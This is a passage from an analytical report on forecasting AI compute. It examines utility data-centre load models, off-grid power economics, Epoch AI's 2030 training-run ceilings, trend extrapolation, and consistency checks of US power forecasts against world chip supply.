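Georgia Power's version is its Load Realization Model. According to staff testimony to the Georgia Public Service Commission, the company estimates the probabilities that a project will choose Georgia, that it will choose Georgia Power as its supplier, and that it will open after signing a contract. It bases the last probability on earlier projects. The company multiplies the three, then adjusts for delays and for customers using less power than they requested. With invented numbers, a 500 MW project with probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90% has a 43% chance of opening. If such customers use 80% of the power they request, the project adds 173 MW to the expected load. Bessasparis and colleagues explain that the company runs thousands of simulations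 of the whole list of projects and adds the median result to its ordinary forecast.

Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025), testifying for the regulator's staff in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, report that large loads were coming in well below the model's forecasts, mainly because data centres used less power than expected or developers cancelled them. Georgia Power's forecast for the winter of 2027 had fallen by more than 1,000 MW since 2023. Staff also objected that the model gave data centres better odds than other customers. Reducing those odds by 25% would lower forecast peak demand by around 2,000 MW through 2032, according to Latitude Media's *In Georgia, stakeholders still can't agree on data center load growth numbers*.

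Georgia Power denies that its demand is speculative, and told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that customers had committed to 11,000 MW (*Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise*, 2025). Trokey and colleagues count only about 1,900 MW of the requested capacity as backed by contracts under the state's new rules. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a commitment, because many customers signed in 2023 and 2024 under older terms that let them leave without penalty. A filing with the Georgia Public Service Commission describes both the company's and the staff's forecasts as speculative, because there is so little history for this type of customer.

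Some utilities avoid estimating probabilities and count only signed contracts. Stricter terms can also reduce the amount of power requested. In Ohio, the regulator required data centres to pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the power they request, whether or not they use it. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Bessasparis and colleagues suggest the rule may have caused the drop. The figures don't show how much of the missing 17 GW was duplicate or speculative and how much was real demand that moved elsewhere. Even real projects tend to request more power than they use. At the Californian utility PG&E, the peak load of data centres averages about 67% of their nameplate load.

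Correct weights give the right expected total, but the range around it can still be far too narrow if the forecast wrongly treats projects as independent. If 100 projects of 100 MW each have a 50% chance of opening on time, the expected total is 5 GW. If the projects are independent, the outcome will fall between 4 and 6 GW about 95% of the time. But if a turbine shortage has a 50% chance of happening, and each project's chance of opening on time is 30% with the shortage and 70% without it, the expected total is still 5 GW, while the outcome will be close to either 3 GW or 7 GW.

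A simulation therefore has to draw the shared events first and the individual projects second. According to Latitude Media, Georgia's staff criticised the utility's model for leaving out economic uncertainty, which could shrink or delay the whole data-centre pipeline. Large projects also cluster in a few places, so errors about where and when they will open don't average out, as Xie and colleagues note.

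### What waiting costs

A long grid queue limits computing only if developers have to wait in it. They can instead build their own power plants and pay more for electricity. Newkirk and colleagues calculated when this is worthwhile for a site with 100,000 H100s and a peak load of about 131 MW, at more than 4,000 locations across the continental United States.

At each location they compared a grid connection with three off-grid options: a gas plant with diesel backup, and two solar-and-battery systems, one distributing alternating current (AC) and the other direct current (DC). The DC system needs less conversion equipment and produced electricity about 18% more cheaply than the AC one. The researchers simulated the sites hour by hour and sized the off-grid systems to meet the full load at least 99% of the time. They then added the cost of delay:

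speed-adjusted cost = (capital + operating costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

All amounts are discounted at 7% a year. The value of lost computing is the number of idle chips, times the hours until the site opens, times $2.40, the hourly rent of an H100. For 100,000 chips, this comes to $2.1 billion a year. In the model, solar takes two years to build, gas takes four, and the wait for a grid connection varies by region.

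The grid was generally the cheapest option when the researchers counted only the cost of electricity. When they also counted the cost of lost computing, DC solar was cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in 15%. With gas plants ready in three years instead of four, DC solar was still cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

In West Texas, for example, DC solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the study's grid price of 5.5 cents for Houston. By the study's figures, the extra cost over the life of the site has a present value of roughly $2 billion, about as much as the idle chips lose in one year. The more expensive power is therefore worth buying if it lets the site open a little more than a year sooner. In East Texas and Georgia, where grid power is cheap and a connection takes three years, the grid was still the better choice.

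The result depends heavily on the value of a chip-hour. At the median location, DC solar beats the grid if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61, but the threshold ranges from under $1 in the sunniest places to over $4 in the cloudiest. The $2.40 estimate may be too high because it assumes that the developer already owns the chips. A developer that expects a long wait can order them later. This saves about 86 cents an hour, which is the price of a $30,000 chip spread over four years, and reduces the loss from waiting to about $1.54 an hour. At that value, the grid would beat DC solar in roughly half the locations.

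Other assumptions are open to question. Newkirk and colleagues estimate the wait for a grid connection from the queues for power plants, because they had no better data on data centres. They assume that land is available and that suppliers can deliver DC equipment at scale, though some of the protective devices are not yet on the market. But they also leave out the cost of the grid upgrades that a large site may need, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is.

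The bigger limitation for a forecast of total computing is that the model covers one site at a time. Supplying 30 GW this way would take about 230 such sites. If developers ordered them all at once, the extra demand could raise panel and battery prices and lengthen the two-year building time that solar's advantage depends on.

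## Combining separate limits into one forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that one developer could carry out in 2030. It considered the limits set by chips and power, as well as by the data available for training and the time signals take to travel between chips. It converted each limit into the largest run that limit would allow.

| Ceiling | Largest run in 2030, FLOP (80% range) | What the range assumes |
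|---|---|---|
| Power | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 2 to 45 GW for one run, spread across the United States |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens |
| Communication delay | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | Training for up to nine months |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible, and that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips. The largest runs would reach that size by 2030 if they kept growing fourfold a year, so the forecast mainly tested whether the trend could continue. A run of that size would need about 16 million H100-equivalents for six months, well below the median estimate of the chip limit, 100 million.

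The comparison needs to use one unit and one date because the input that grows slowest isn't always the one that runs short. A teaching calculator on a Stanford course site, which the site describes as a toy, instead takes the lowest of the inputs' yearly growth rates. Its defaults are 45% for chips, 35% for networking, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, so it puts the growth of computing at 15%. But if the power supply started at three times what the chips needed, the chips would take almost five years to use up the surplus at these rates.

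The power ceiling is itself a combination. A developer can train on one campus or spread the run over several, so Epoch AI took whichever option allowed the larger run. Spreading the run requires both power and fast links between the sites, so for that option it took the smaller of the two:

power ceiling = max(one campus, min(power across sites, links between sites))

A single campus of 1 to 5 GW would allow 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP. The links would allow 3×10²⁹ to 2×10³¹, so they would rarely be the limit.

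### The data ceiling

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, not counting duplicates. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion.

To convert tokens into FLOP, Epoch AI used the Chinchilla rule, which comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues. The rule is that a developer gets the most from a given amount of computing by training on about 20 tokens for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so:

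FLOP = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

For 500 trillion tokens this gives 7.5×10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the compute of the on-trend run, so web text alone would not have been enough for that run.

Epoch AI then added about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It is unclear how much text these are worth, so Epoch AI used a range of 2 to 290 tokens for each image or second of video, with a central estimate of 22. At 22 tokens each, they add 440 trillion tokens and raise the ceiling to about 2.7×10²⁹. Epoch AI described the gain from images and video as tenfold, which would require the data to triple, but its central figures raise the ceiling by a factor of about 3.5.

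The formula squares the number of tokens, so a 50-fold range in data becomes a range of more than 2,500-fold in computing, which makes the data ceiling the least certain of the four. Epoch AI illustrated the top of the range with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. If that total doubles by 2030, and developers discard 80% as low quality and train on the rest ten times, the result is equivalent to 24 quadrillion tokens.

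The Chinchilla rule is also only a guide. A developer that runs out of data can keep enlarging its model, though with smaller gains. On the other hand, many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Epoch AI noted that such models could exhaust the data with a tenth of the computing or less. Its estimate leaves out both possibilities.

### The delay ceiling

A developer trains a model on one batch of data at a time and adjusts the parameters after each batch. Using more chips speeds up the work on a batch, but the data still has to pass through the model's layers in order, and the chips have to exchange results along the way. Each exchange takes several microseconds, so there is a minimum time for each batch. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version of the limit:

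training time ≥ (20 × parameters ÷ tokens per batch) × 4 × layers × delay

A model with 400 trillion parameters needs 8 quadrillion training tokens, or 2 billion batches of 4 million tokens each. If the model has 120 layers and each exchange takes 9 microseconds, a batch takes at least 4.3 milliseconds and the whole run takes at least 100 days. The run uses about 2×10³¹ FLOP, and adding chips would not shorten it.

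The August forecast assumed larger batches, training runs of up to nine months and longer delays between servers. Even the low end of its range for this ceiling, 3×10³⁰ FLOP, is 15 times the size of the on-trend run, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the result for 2030.

### How much one developer can use

The chip and power ceilings both depend on how much of the total a single developer can put into one run. Epoch AI estimated this as:

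33% of AI capacity × 80% of that for training = 26%

The 33% is Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. Epoch AI put Google's stock at 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, out of a total of 1.5 million to 3.5 million. Epoch AI used the same share for power because it had better data on chips.

The 80% comes from a rule of thumb, which assumes that a developer uses as much computing to run last year's model as it used to train it. If training computing grows fourfold each year, the developer now needs four units for training for every unit it uses to run the older model, so training takes four-fifths, or 80%, of the total. Epoch AI gave a range of 16% to 40% for the combined share, which reflects only the uncertainty about the largest developer's share of chips, estimated at 20% to 50%.

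### Why the minimum is lower than the lowest median

When each ceiling is a range, the lowest median overstates how much compute all the inputs together will probably allow. Suppose power and chips each have a median ceiling of 2×10²⁹ FLOP. Each ceiling has a 50% chance of being above that level, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are is only 25%.

The median of the minimum is the level that both ceilings have a 50% chance of exceeding. Each must then have a 71% chance of exceeding it, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If the logarithm of each ceiling follows a bell curve, that level is about 7.5×10²⁸. The result depends on how closely the ceilings move together, and on how many there are:

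| Ceilings, each with a median of 2×10²⁹ FLOP | Median of the lowest |
|---|---|
| Two, perfectly correlated | 2×10²⁹ |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | about 10²⁹ |
| Two, independent | 7.5×10²⁸ |
| Four, independent | 3.3×10²⁸ |

Adding another uncertain ceiling to the list therefore lowers the forecast, even without evidence that the new input is scarce. The effect is small if the new ceiling is far above the others, as the delay ceiling is.

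We can roughly check Epoch AI's conclusion using its own published ranges. If we fit a bell curve to the logarithm of each range and treat the four ceilings as independent, the median of the lowest ceiling is about 10²⁹ FLOP. All four ceilings exceed 2×10²⁹ FLOP in only about a third of cases. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between power and chips raises this share slightly, to 37%.

This makes it hard to justify "likely feasible" from the ranges alone. But the power estimate was cautious, and Epoch AI argued that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power with three to five years' notice. If that is right, its conclusion is reasonable, but it depends more on the argument about new power stations than on the calculation.

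### The correlations Epoch AI imposed

To represent uncertainty, Epoch AI ran a simulation that draws a random value for each input many times. It linked some of the draws with a Gaussian copula, a technique that makes high values of one input tend to come with high values of another without changing the range of either. These were the main links:

| Inputs | Correlation | Epoch AI's reason |
|---|---|---|
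| Growth of data-centre power and of chip production | 0.5 | Investment in chips goes with investment in power |
| Growth of data-centre power and size of the largest campus | 0.5 | Larger campuses suggest faster growth in total power |
| Growth of data-centre power and links between sites | 0.3 | Developers who expand power will also expand links |
| Length of training and growth of power | 0.5 | Developers train for longer if power is short |
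| Length of training and growth of chip production | 0.5 | Developers train for longer if chips are short |
| Length of training and improvement in chips | −0.7 | Developers train for longer if chips improve slowly |

Epoch AI also used 0.7 for each pair among the stocks of text, images and video.

The correlations of training length with growth in power and with chip production seem to have the wrong sign. If developers train for longer when power or chips are short, both should be negative. Epoch AI used a negative correlation for improvement in chips, where the reasoning is similar. If the simulation used the printed signs, it combined long runs with plentiful power and chips, which made the range of outcomes too wide.

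Power and chip supply are correlated because utilities and chip makers both expand in an investment boom and hold back in a slump. Treating them as independent would produce too many cases with plenty of one and very little of the other, which would make the forecast too low.

A correlation between inputs can't represent how a developer would respond to a shortage of one of them. If one draw has enough power for 5×10²⁸ FLOP and enough chips for 5×10²⁹, its result is 5×10²⁸. A real developer with nine-tenths of its chips idle would look for more power, perhaps by building its own plant. A higher correlation makes such lopsided draws rarer, but the scarcer input still sets the result when they occur.

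With two independent ceilings like those in the example above, the higher one is typically about 5.5 times the lower. If developers could always close half of that gap on a logarithmic scale, they would typically raise the scarcer input about 2.4 times, and the median would return to 2×10²⁹, the same as with perfect correlation. Whether they could do this depends on prices and lead times, which the simulation doesn't include.

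### Is the list of inputs complete?

The minimum rule gives too high a result if it leaves out a limit that binds. The August forecast mentioned one such limit in a note but did not model it. Chips have to move data in and out of their own memory as well as exchange it with each other, and when a developer divides a run among too many chips, the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. On the hardware of the time, Epoch AI expected this to matter sooner than latency.

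In later work, Epoch AI found that a three-month training run with the hardware and methods of 2024 becomes inefficient beyond about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the size it had earlier called feasible. But this limit depends heavily on how large a batch developers can use without wasting compute. When Epoch AI substituted a more optimistic rule for batch size, from a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, the limit rose to about 3×10³⁰ FLOP, so this one assumption determines whether the limit is well below or well above the on-trend run.

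This limit also differs from a shortage of chips or power because a developer can exceed it by accepting less useful work from each chip. It is better to include it as falling efficiency in the chip and power estimates than as a fifth limit.

The ceilings also need to cover the same geographic area. Epoch AI compared a power estimate for the United States with a chip estimate for the world, though it noted that developers might prefer to build in other countries. If the rest of the world had as much power for AI as the United States, and a developer could use 26% of the combined total, its power ceiling would double.

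### Replacing data with computing

Data has become the clearest exception to the minimum rule's assumption of fixed proportions, because developers can use chips to produce more of it.

Epoch AI left synthetic data, meaning data that AI models generate, out of its 2024 ceiling because the evidence was mixed, but it did estimate how much computing such data would require. The estimate assumes that an existing model writes the training text for a new one that will use ten times as much computing. To make the text good enough, the old model has to reason step by step, which takes about ten times the usual computing. Producing each token then takes about as much computing as training the new model on it, so synthetic data roughly doubles the computing needed.

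By 2025 developers were widely using reasoning training, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer reinforces the attempts that succeed. The computing goes into producing the attempts, so the developer needs far less new human writing. Epoch AI concluded in *AI in 2030* that human text might run out by 2030 but data as a whole would not. Training sets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, but Epoch thought computing could keep growing even if human data grew much more slowly.

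The 2024 data ceiling therefore no longer works as a fixed limit. If we drop it from the rough combination of Epoch AI's ranges, the chance that all the included ceilings exceed 2×10²⁹ FLOP rises from about 33% to 40%. The increase is small because power was already the tighter limit.

Chip supply now limits training more, partly because developers also use chips to produce training data. If half of a developer's computing goes into producing data, a chip ceiling of 9×10²⁹ FLOP leaves 4.5×10²⁹ FLOP for training on it. Reasoning training also uses each chip less efficiently, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, because generating text is less efficient than training on it.

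It is also uncertain how much synthetic data can help. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Elsewhere, a model trained on too much of its own output may stop improving or get worse.

### Are the shares stable?

Later estimates of the largest developer's share are well below 33%, including the estimate of 10% to 15% for OpenAI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips at that time, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of them. Google rents many of the chips to other companies and uses others for products such as recommendation systems. The 2024 estimate treated all of Google's chips as available to one laboratory.

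If the largest developer has 12% of capacity and uses 80% of that for training, it can put about 10% of total capacity into one run. With 30 GW available for AI, the run would get 3 GW instead of 8 GW. Under Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions, 3 GW is enough for roughly 10²⁹ FLOP.

The 80% is probably also too high, at least for a single run. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

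These percentages are not directly comparable with the 80%, because they measure spending over a year, while the forecast depends on the share of chips in use at one time. A company that used 40% of its research chips for a three-month run would spend 10% of its yearly research budget on it. But Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that the largest runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while they were under way, a tenth of the share in the 2024 forecast.

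Because the share is low today, part of the growth in the forecast comes from concentrating chips in one run, which a developer can do only once. The low share doesn't rule out reaching 26%. Epoch AI expected installed capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year and the largest runs to grow four- to fivefold, and at those rates the share would rise from 2.5% to 26% in three to four years.

The leading developers' shares of the world's computing power are also changing quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world total triples, they have about 80% within five years. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* show spending on computing growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

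Shares can also change through contracts. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore separates the computing power that developers use from what they own. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are especially uncertain.

### Investment as an assumption

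Epoch AI estimates that an on-trend training run in 2030 would need a cluster costing about $200 billion. It considered such spending at least plausible but did not forecast investment decisions. That is fair for a forecast of technical feasibility, but it leaves out the probability that anyone will carry out the run.

The ceilings are also hard to separate from investment, because they are based on suppliers' expansion plans. If spending fell, suppliers would cancel some of the expansion included in the forecast. A separate ceiling for money would not capture this, because the same cut in spending would also lower the chip and power ceilings.

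Evidence since 2024 suggests that developers can raise very large sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic will use, with about $34.5 billion paying for Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres. Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the main limit on the leading developers in the near term.

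The loans depended partly on support from suppliers. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of that debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't support, although the unsupported debt would also be repaid later. A $200 billion cluster would cost about four times as much as the whole programme, and it is unclear whether suppliers could guarantee that much debt for several developers at once.

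## Checking a forecast against trends and totals

Every limit in a bottom-up forecast is an estimate, and the forecast may leave some limits out. A forecaster can check the result by extending the past growth of total compute, which reflects every constraint the industry has met so far, including any missing from the forecast. The forecaster can also add up forecasts for separate regions or companies and see whether the sum exceeds what the world can supply.

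### Fitting a trend

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks a series, such as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, and estimates the factor by which it grows in a year. The usual method is to plot the logarithm of the series against time and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the growth factor. Then:

future level = latest level × (growth factor)^years

The growth factor depends heavily on the start date. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, so a fit that includes 2023 gives a higher rate than one that begins later. The table shows how much this would have mattered to a forecaster in autumn 2024, using lines fitted to Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's quarterly sales, in H100-equivalents, up to the third quarter of that year.

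| First quarter in the fit | Growth per year | Growth over the next six years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 4.0× | 3,800× |
| Q1 2023 | 3.9× | 3,400× |
| Q3 2023 | 2.4× | 190× |
| Q1 2024 | 2.1× | 90× |

Starting the fit in early 2024 instead of early 2023 cuts the six-year forecast by a factor of almost 40. The sales figures don't show which start date is right. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100. A forecaster who thought such a surge was unlikely to happen again would have started the fit after it and come close to the growth rate since then.

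The same difficulty has returned in 2026. Epoch AI's data show a possible further slowdown, but it may be only a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter. It will take several more quarters of sales to tell a lull from a lasting change.

A trend check also depends on whether the series measures total or new capacity. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that the world's total computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The October finding gives a doubling time of nine months, but for new capacity, so the two figures don't by themselves show a slowdown. Total capacity takes time to adjust when sales growth changes. If new capacity rises 2.5-fold from the 13 million H100-equivalents added in 2025, total capacity grows from 20 million to about 52 million, or 2.6-fold.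 Epoch AI also estimates that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year.

Growth rates for single sites are different again. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months over about the same period, or 2.3-fold a year. The ratio between the yearly rates is about 1.4, which agrees with the 40% yearly improvement in chips' energy efficiency.

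### The largest supercomputer in 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates the size of the leading single system. The researchers searched company announcements, news and public rankings for AI supercomputers, then fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened between 2019 and March 2025. Their projections for 2030 start from xAI's Colossus, the leading system at the time.

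| Quantity | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year (90% interval) | Leading system, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP per second | 2×10²⁰ | 2.5× (2.4 to 2.7) | 2×10²² |
| Chips | 200,000 | 1.6× (1.5 to 1.8) | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9× (1.8 to 2.1) | $200 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 2.0× (1.6 to 2.2) | 9 GW |

The study gives only single figures for 2030, but small differences in growth compound over five years, so the interval for power growth corresponds to roughly 3.5 to 19 GW in 2030. That range covers only the uncertainty in fitting the line, not the choice of data series or the possibility that the trend will break.

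The forecast depends heavily on which series is extended. The speed of the top-ten systems grew 2.5-fold a year, but the speed of the single most powerful system grew only about twofold a year. That record speed rose 57-fold between June 2019, when the US government's Summit held the record, and March 2025. Extending the slower rate gives 8×10²¹ FLOP per second in 2030, less than half the published figure. The 2.5-fold rate is probably the better guide because it is fitted to 57 systems, while the record series depends on just two machines, and Summit was unusually large for its time. The study leaves systems from before 2019 out of the fit because its data on them are sparse, and the researchers say including them would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers.

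Another weakness is that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, by the researchers' estimate. If that share has stayed constant, the measured growth rate is unaffected. But if companies have become more secretive about their largest systems, capacity has grown faster than measured.

The chip projection also assumes that chips in leading systems will keep getting 1.6 times faster each year. The 16-bit speed of AI chips in general has grown only 1.38 times a year. The researchers attribute the difference to leading systems using leading chips. If progress in those systems fell to the general rate, reaching 2×10²² FLOP per second would take nearly 4 million chips instead of 2 million.

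The researchers then compared each projection with estimates of supply. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of the world's output in 2030, depending on how fast production grows. The building would add about $90 billion to the $200 billion for hardware, a sum they considered compatible with companies' announced plans. They thought power would probably be the main constraint, because no known industrial site used several gigawatts. A developer could get around this by spreading training over several sites. The trend for a single system would then end without limiting the size of training runs.

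### The power needed for the largest run

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, projects the peak power demand of the largest training run. Its simpler projection extends the trend in power demand itself, which grew 2.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2025. Starting at about 100 MW, the projection reaches a little over 4 GW by 2030.

Its main projection breaks the trend into parts:

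growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

EPRI assumes that each year training compute grows 3.6- to 4.9-fold, efficiency improves by 33% to 52% and training runs lengthen by 10% to 20%. With middle values, power demand grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6, each year. A simulation that draws random values for all three gives annual growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold and a power demand of 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

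This method generally gives a higher result than the simple trend because EPRI expects the length of training runs to grow more slowly. It has grown by 26% to 50% a year, and many runs now take more than 100 days. If that growth fell from 26% to 15% a year and compute kept growing as before, developers would need almost 60% more power after five years than if it had stayed at 26%. EPRI acknowledges that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute, which could keep power demand on its old trend. Breaking a trend into parts makes the assumptions visible, but unlike simple extrapolation, it requires the forecaster to know how the parts affect one another.

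EPRI did not model supply limits in detail and said it was unclear whether 10 GW runs would be feasible by 2030. Its range describes how much power developers will need if they keep scaling. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast allowed 8 GW for a single run, which is in the middle of EPRI's range, so the two forecasts are compatible for much of the range but not at the top.

### The trend as a default

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, makes the most general case for extrapolation, arguing that a forecaster should assume recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. On that assumption, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. AI companies' revenue has been tripling each year. If that continued, revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030,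 which could justify the expense.

Epoch AI found no single compelling reason for the trend to end by then. It thought the most credible causes of a change were a loss of investor confidence or strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI systems taking over much of AI research, the last of which could speed up growth.

The main argument for using trends is that they already include the industry's responses to past shortages. According to EPRI, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Since then, developers have moved from image recognition to language models, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Developers have also made runs longer, bought more efficient chips and begun to train across several sites. A bottom-up forecaster in 2018 would have had to predict these changes.

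However, a trend can't show when a response will stop working. Longer training runs are the clearest example. If run length kept growing by 26% a year from 100 days, it would reach 400 days, or about 13 months, in six years. Earlier work by Epoch AI, which EPRI cites, put the longest worthwhile run at 14 or 15 months. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic gives a gain only once. Lenders may also finance each larger cluster until one is too large for them.

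The trend has not always been steady. EPRI's data show growth of 6.7-fold a year before 2018, so a forecaster who extended that rate would have greatly overestimated later growth. EPRI considers a slowdown from the present rate almost certain by the 2030s unless the economy is transformed, and treats the timing of the slowdown as the main uncertainty.

When a trend exceeds a ceiling, either could be wrong, but the gap between them shows how large a response the trend would require. In the earlier calculation, trend growth in chips required more than 400 GW, while the power estimate allowed 60 GW. Sustaining the trend would therefore take about seven times as much power as forecasters expected. A forecaster can then ask whether anyone could build that much in the time available.

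### Do the parts fit within the total?

Two trends can each look reasonable and still be impossible together. At the growth rates in *AI in 2030*, four- to fivefold a year for training compute and 2.3-fold for installed capacity, the largest run's share of capacity would rise from 2.5% in 2025 to:

| Yearly growth of training compute | Share of world capacity in 2030 | Share if runs also lengthen by 15% a year |
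|---|---|---|
| 4× | 40% | 20% |
| 5× | 121% | 60% |

The upper end of the projected growth therefore cannot last five years unless runs get longer or world capacity grows faster. The lower end passes the test, although a single run would use a much larger share of the world's chips than one does now.

EPRI's figures allow a similar check. One of its estimates puts all US AI data centres at 60 GW in 2030, up from 5 GW in 2025. It assumes that power grows 64% a year, because the computing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown 2.3-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold. Five developers with 4 GW clusters would use a third of the 60 GW. Five with 16 GW clusters would need 80 GW, so the top of EPRI's range could apply to one or two developers but not to all five.

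### Testing US power forecasts against chip supply

Utilities may count the same data centre several times, and adding up their forecasts nationally is a good way to look for the excess. *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) compared such a total with the world's supply of AI chips. The consultancy London Economics International prepared the study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental advocacy group, and the result bears on whether utilities should build new gas plants and pipelines.

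The consultancy combined forecasts from grid operators, utilities and planning agencies covering 77% of the US power sector, using the low case where there was one. The forecasts added up to a 57 GW rise in data-centre demand from 2025 to 2030. To convert this into chips, the consultancy assumed that 59% of a data centre's electricity goes to computing. On that assumption, each chip accounts for a little over 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030, as the number of transistors per chip grows. The 57 GW rise would therefore require roughly 35 million chips.

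London Economics International assumed that the world's output of AI chips would grow by 10.7% a year, enough to add 63 GW of data centres worldwide over the six years. The United States would need more than 90% of those chips to meet the combined forecasts, but it accounts for slightly less than half of world demand. The firm concluded that the combined forecasts were not credible.

The logic is sound, and several of the assumptions favour the utilities. The study omits almost a quarter of the country, and a computing share above 59% would have increased the number of chips needed. The result depends mainly on the 10.7% growth rate, though. The consultancy considered this rate generous because the industry had grown 6.1% a year over the previous decade. But AI chips use a small part of the world's chip-making capacity, so their output can grow much faster than the whole industry's.

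We can see the effect by changing only the growth rate. The study's total of 63 GW implies about 7 GW of new chips in 2025.

| Yearly growth in AI chip output | World supply, 2025 to 2030 | Share needed for 57 GW in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 63 GW | 90% |
| 30% | about 104 GW | 55% |
| 60% | about 217 GW | 26% |

Growth of 30% was the bottom of the range in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, and slightly faster growth would bring the US share down to half. The starting figure also looks too low. OpenAI's figures imply 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 13 million added in 2025 needed about 14 GW. Adding the same amount every year for six years would total about 85 GW.

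The chip test therefore does not show that the utilities' forecasts are too high. With a realistic growth rate, chip supply would rule out only a much larger total. The test also can't show which utilities' forecasts are wrong, since a national total can be correct despite large errors in every state. The duplicate requests and cancelled projects that utilities and regulators have reported are better evidence that the forecasts are too high.

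### How long can the leading developers outgrow the industry?

Comparing a forecast with the world total can also show when a company's growth has to slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Google's and Meta's laboratories probably brings the share to a little under half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for each company.

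| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI add up to about 3.5 million. This is 22% of the world total if chips take one quarter to install, and 30% if they take two.

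Suppose that these three start with 25% and that world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. If their own computing grows by a factor of g each year, they reach the whole of world capacity after t years, where:

0.25 × (g ÷ 2.6)^t = 1

The developers' share of the chips would reach 100% in about three years with fourfold growth and about ten years with threefold growth. This calculation is an illustration, because other users will keep some of the chips and the developers' growth would slow before their share reached 100%. But it shows that a modest difference in growth rates can change the date by several years.

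The growth rates are uncertain, partly because published figures measure different things. Epoch AI's fourfold rate for Anthropic and threefold rate for OpenAI measure spending, which can grow faster or slower than computing power. If each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, a tripling of spending means almost a fourfold rise in computing. But if rental prices rise by 30%, as they did in early 2026, tripled spending buys only 2.3 times as much computing.

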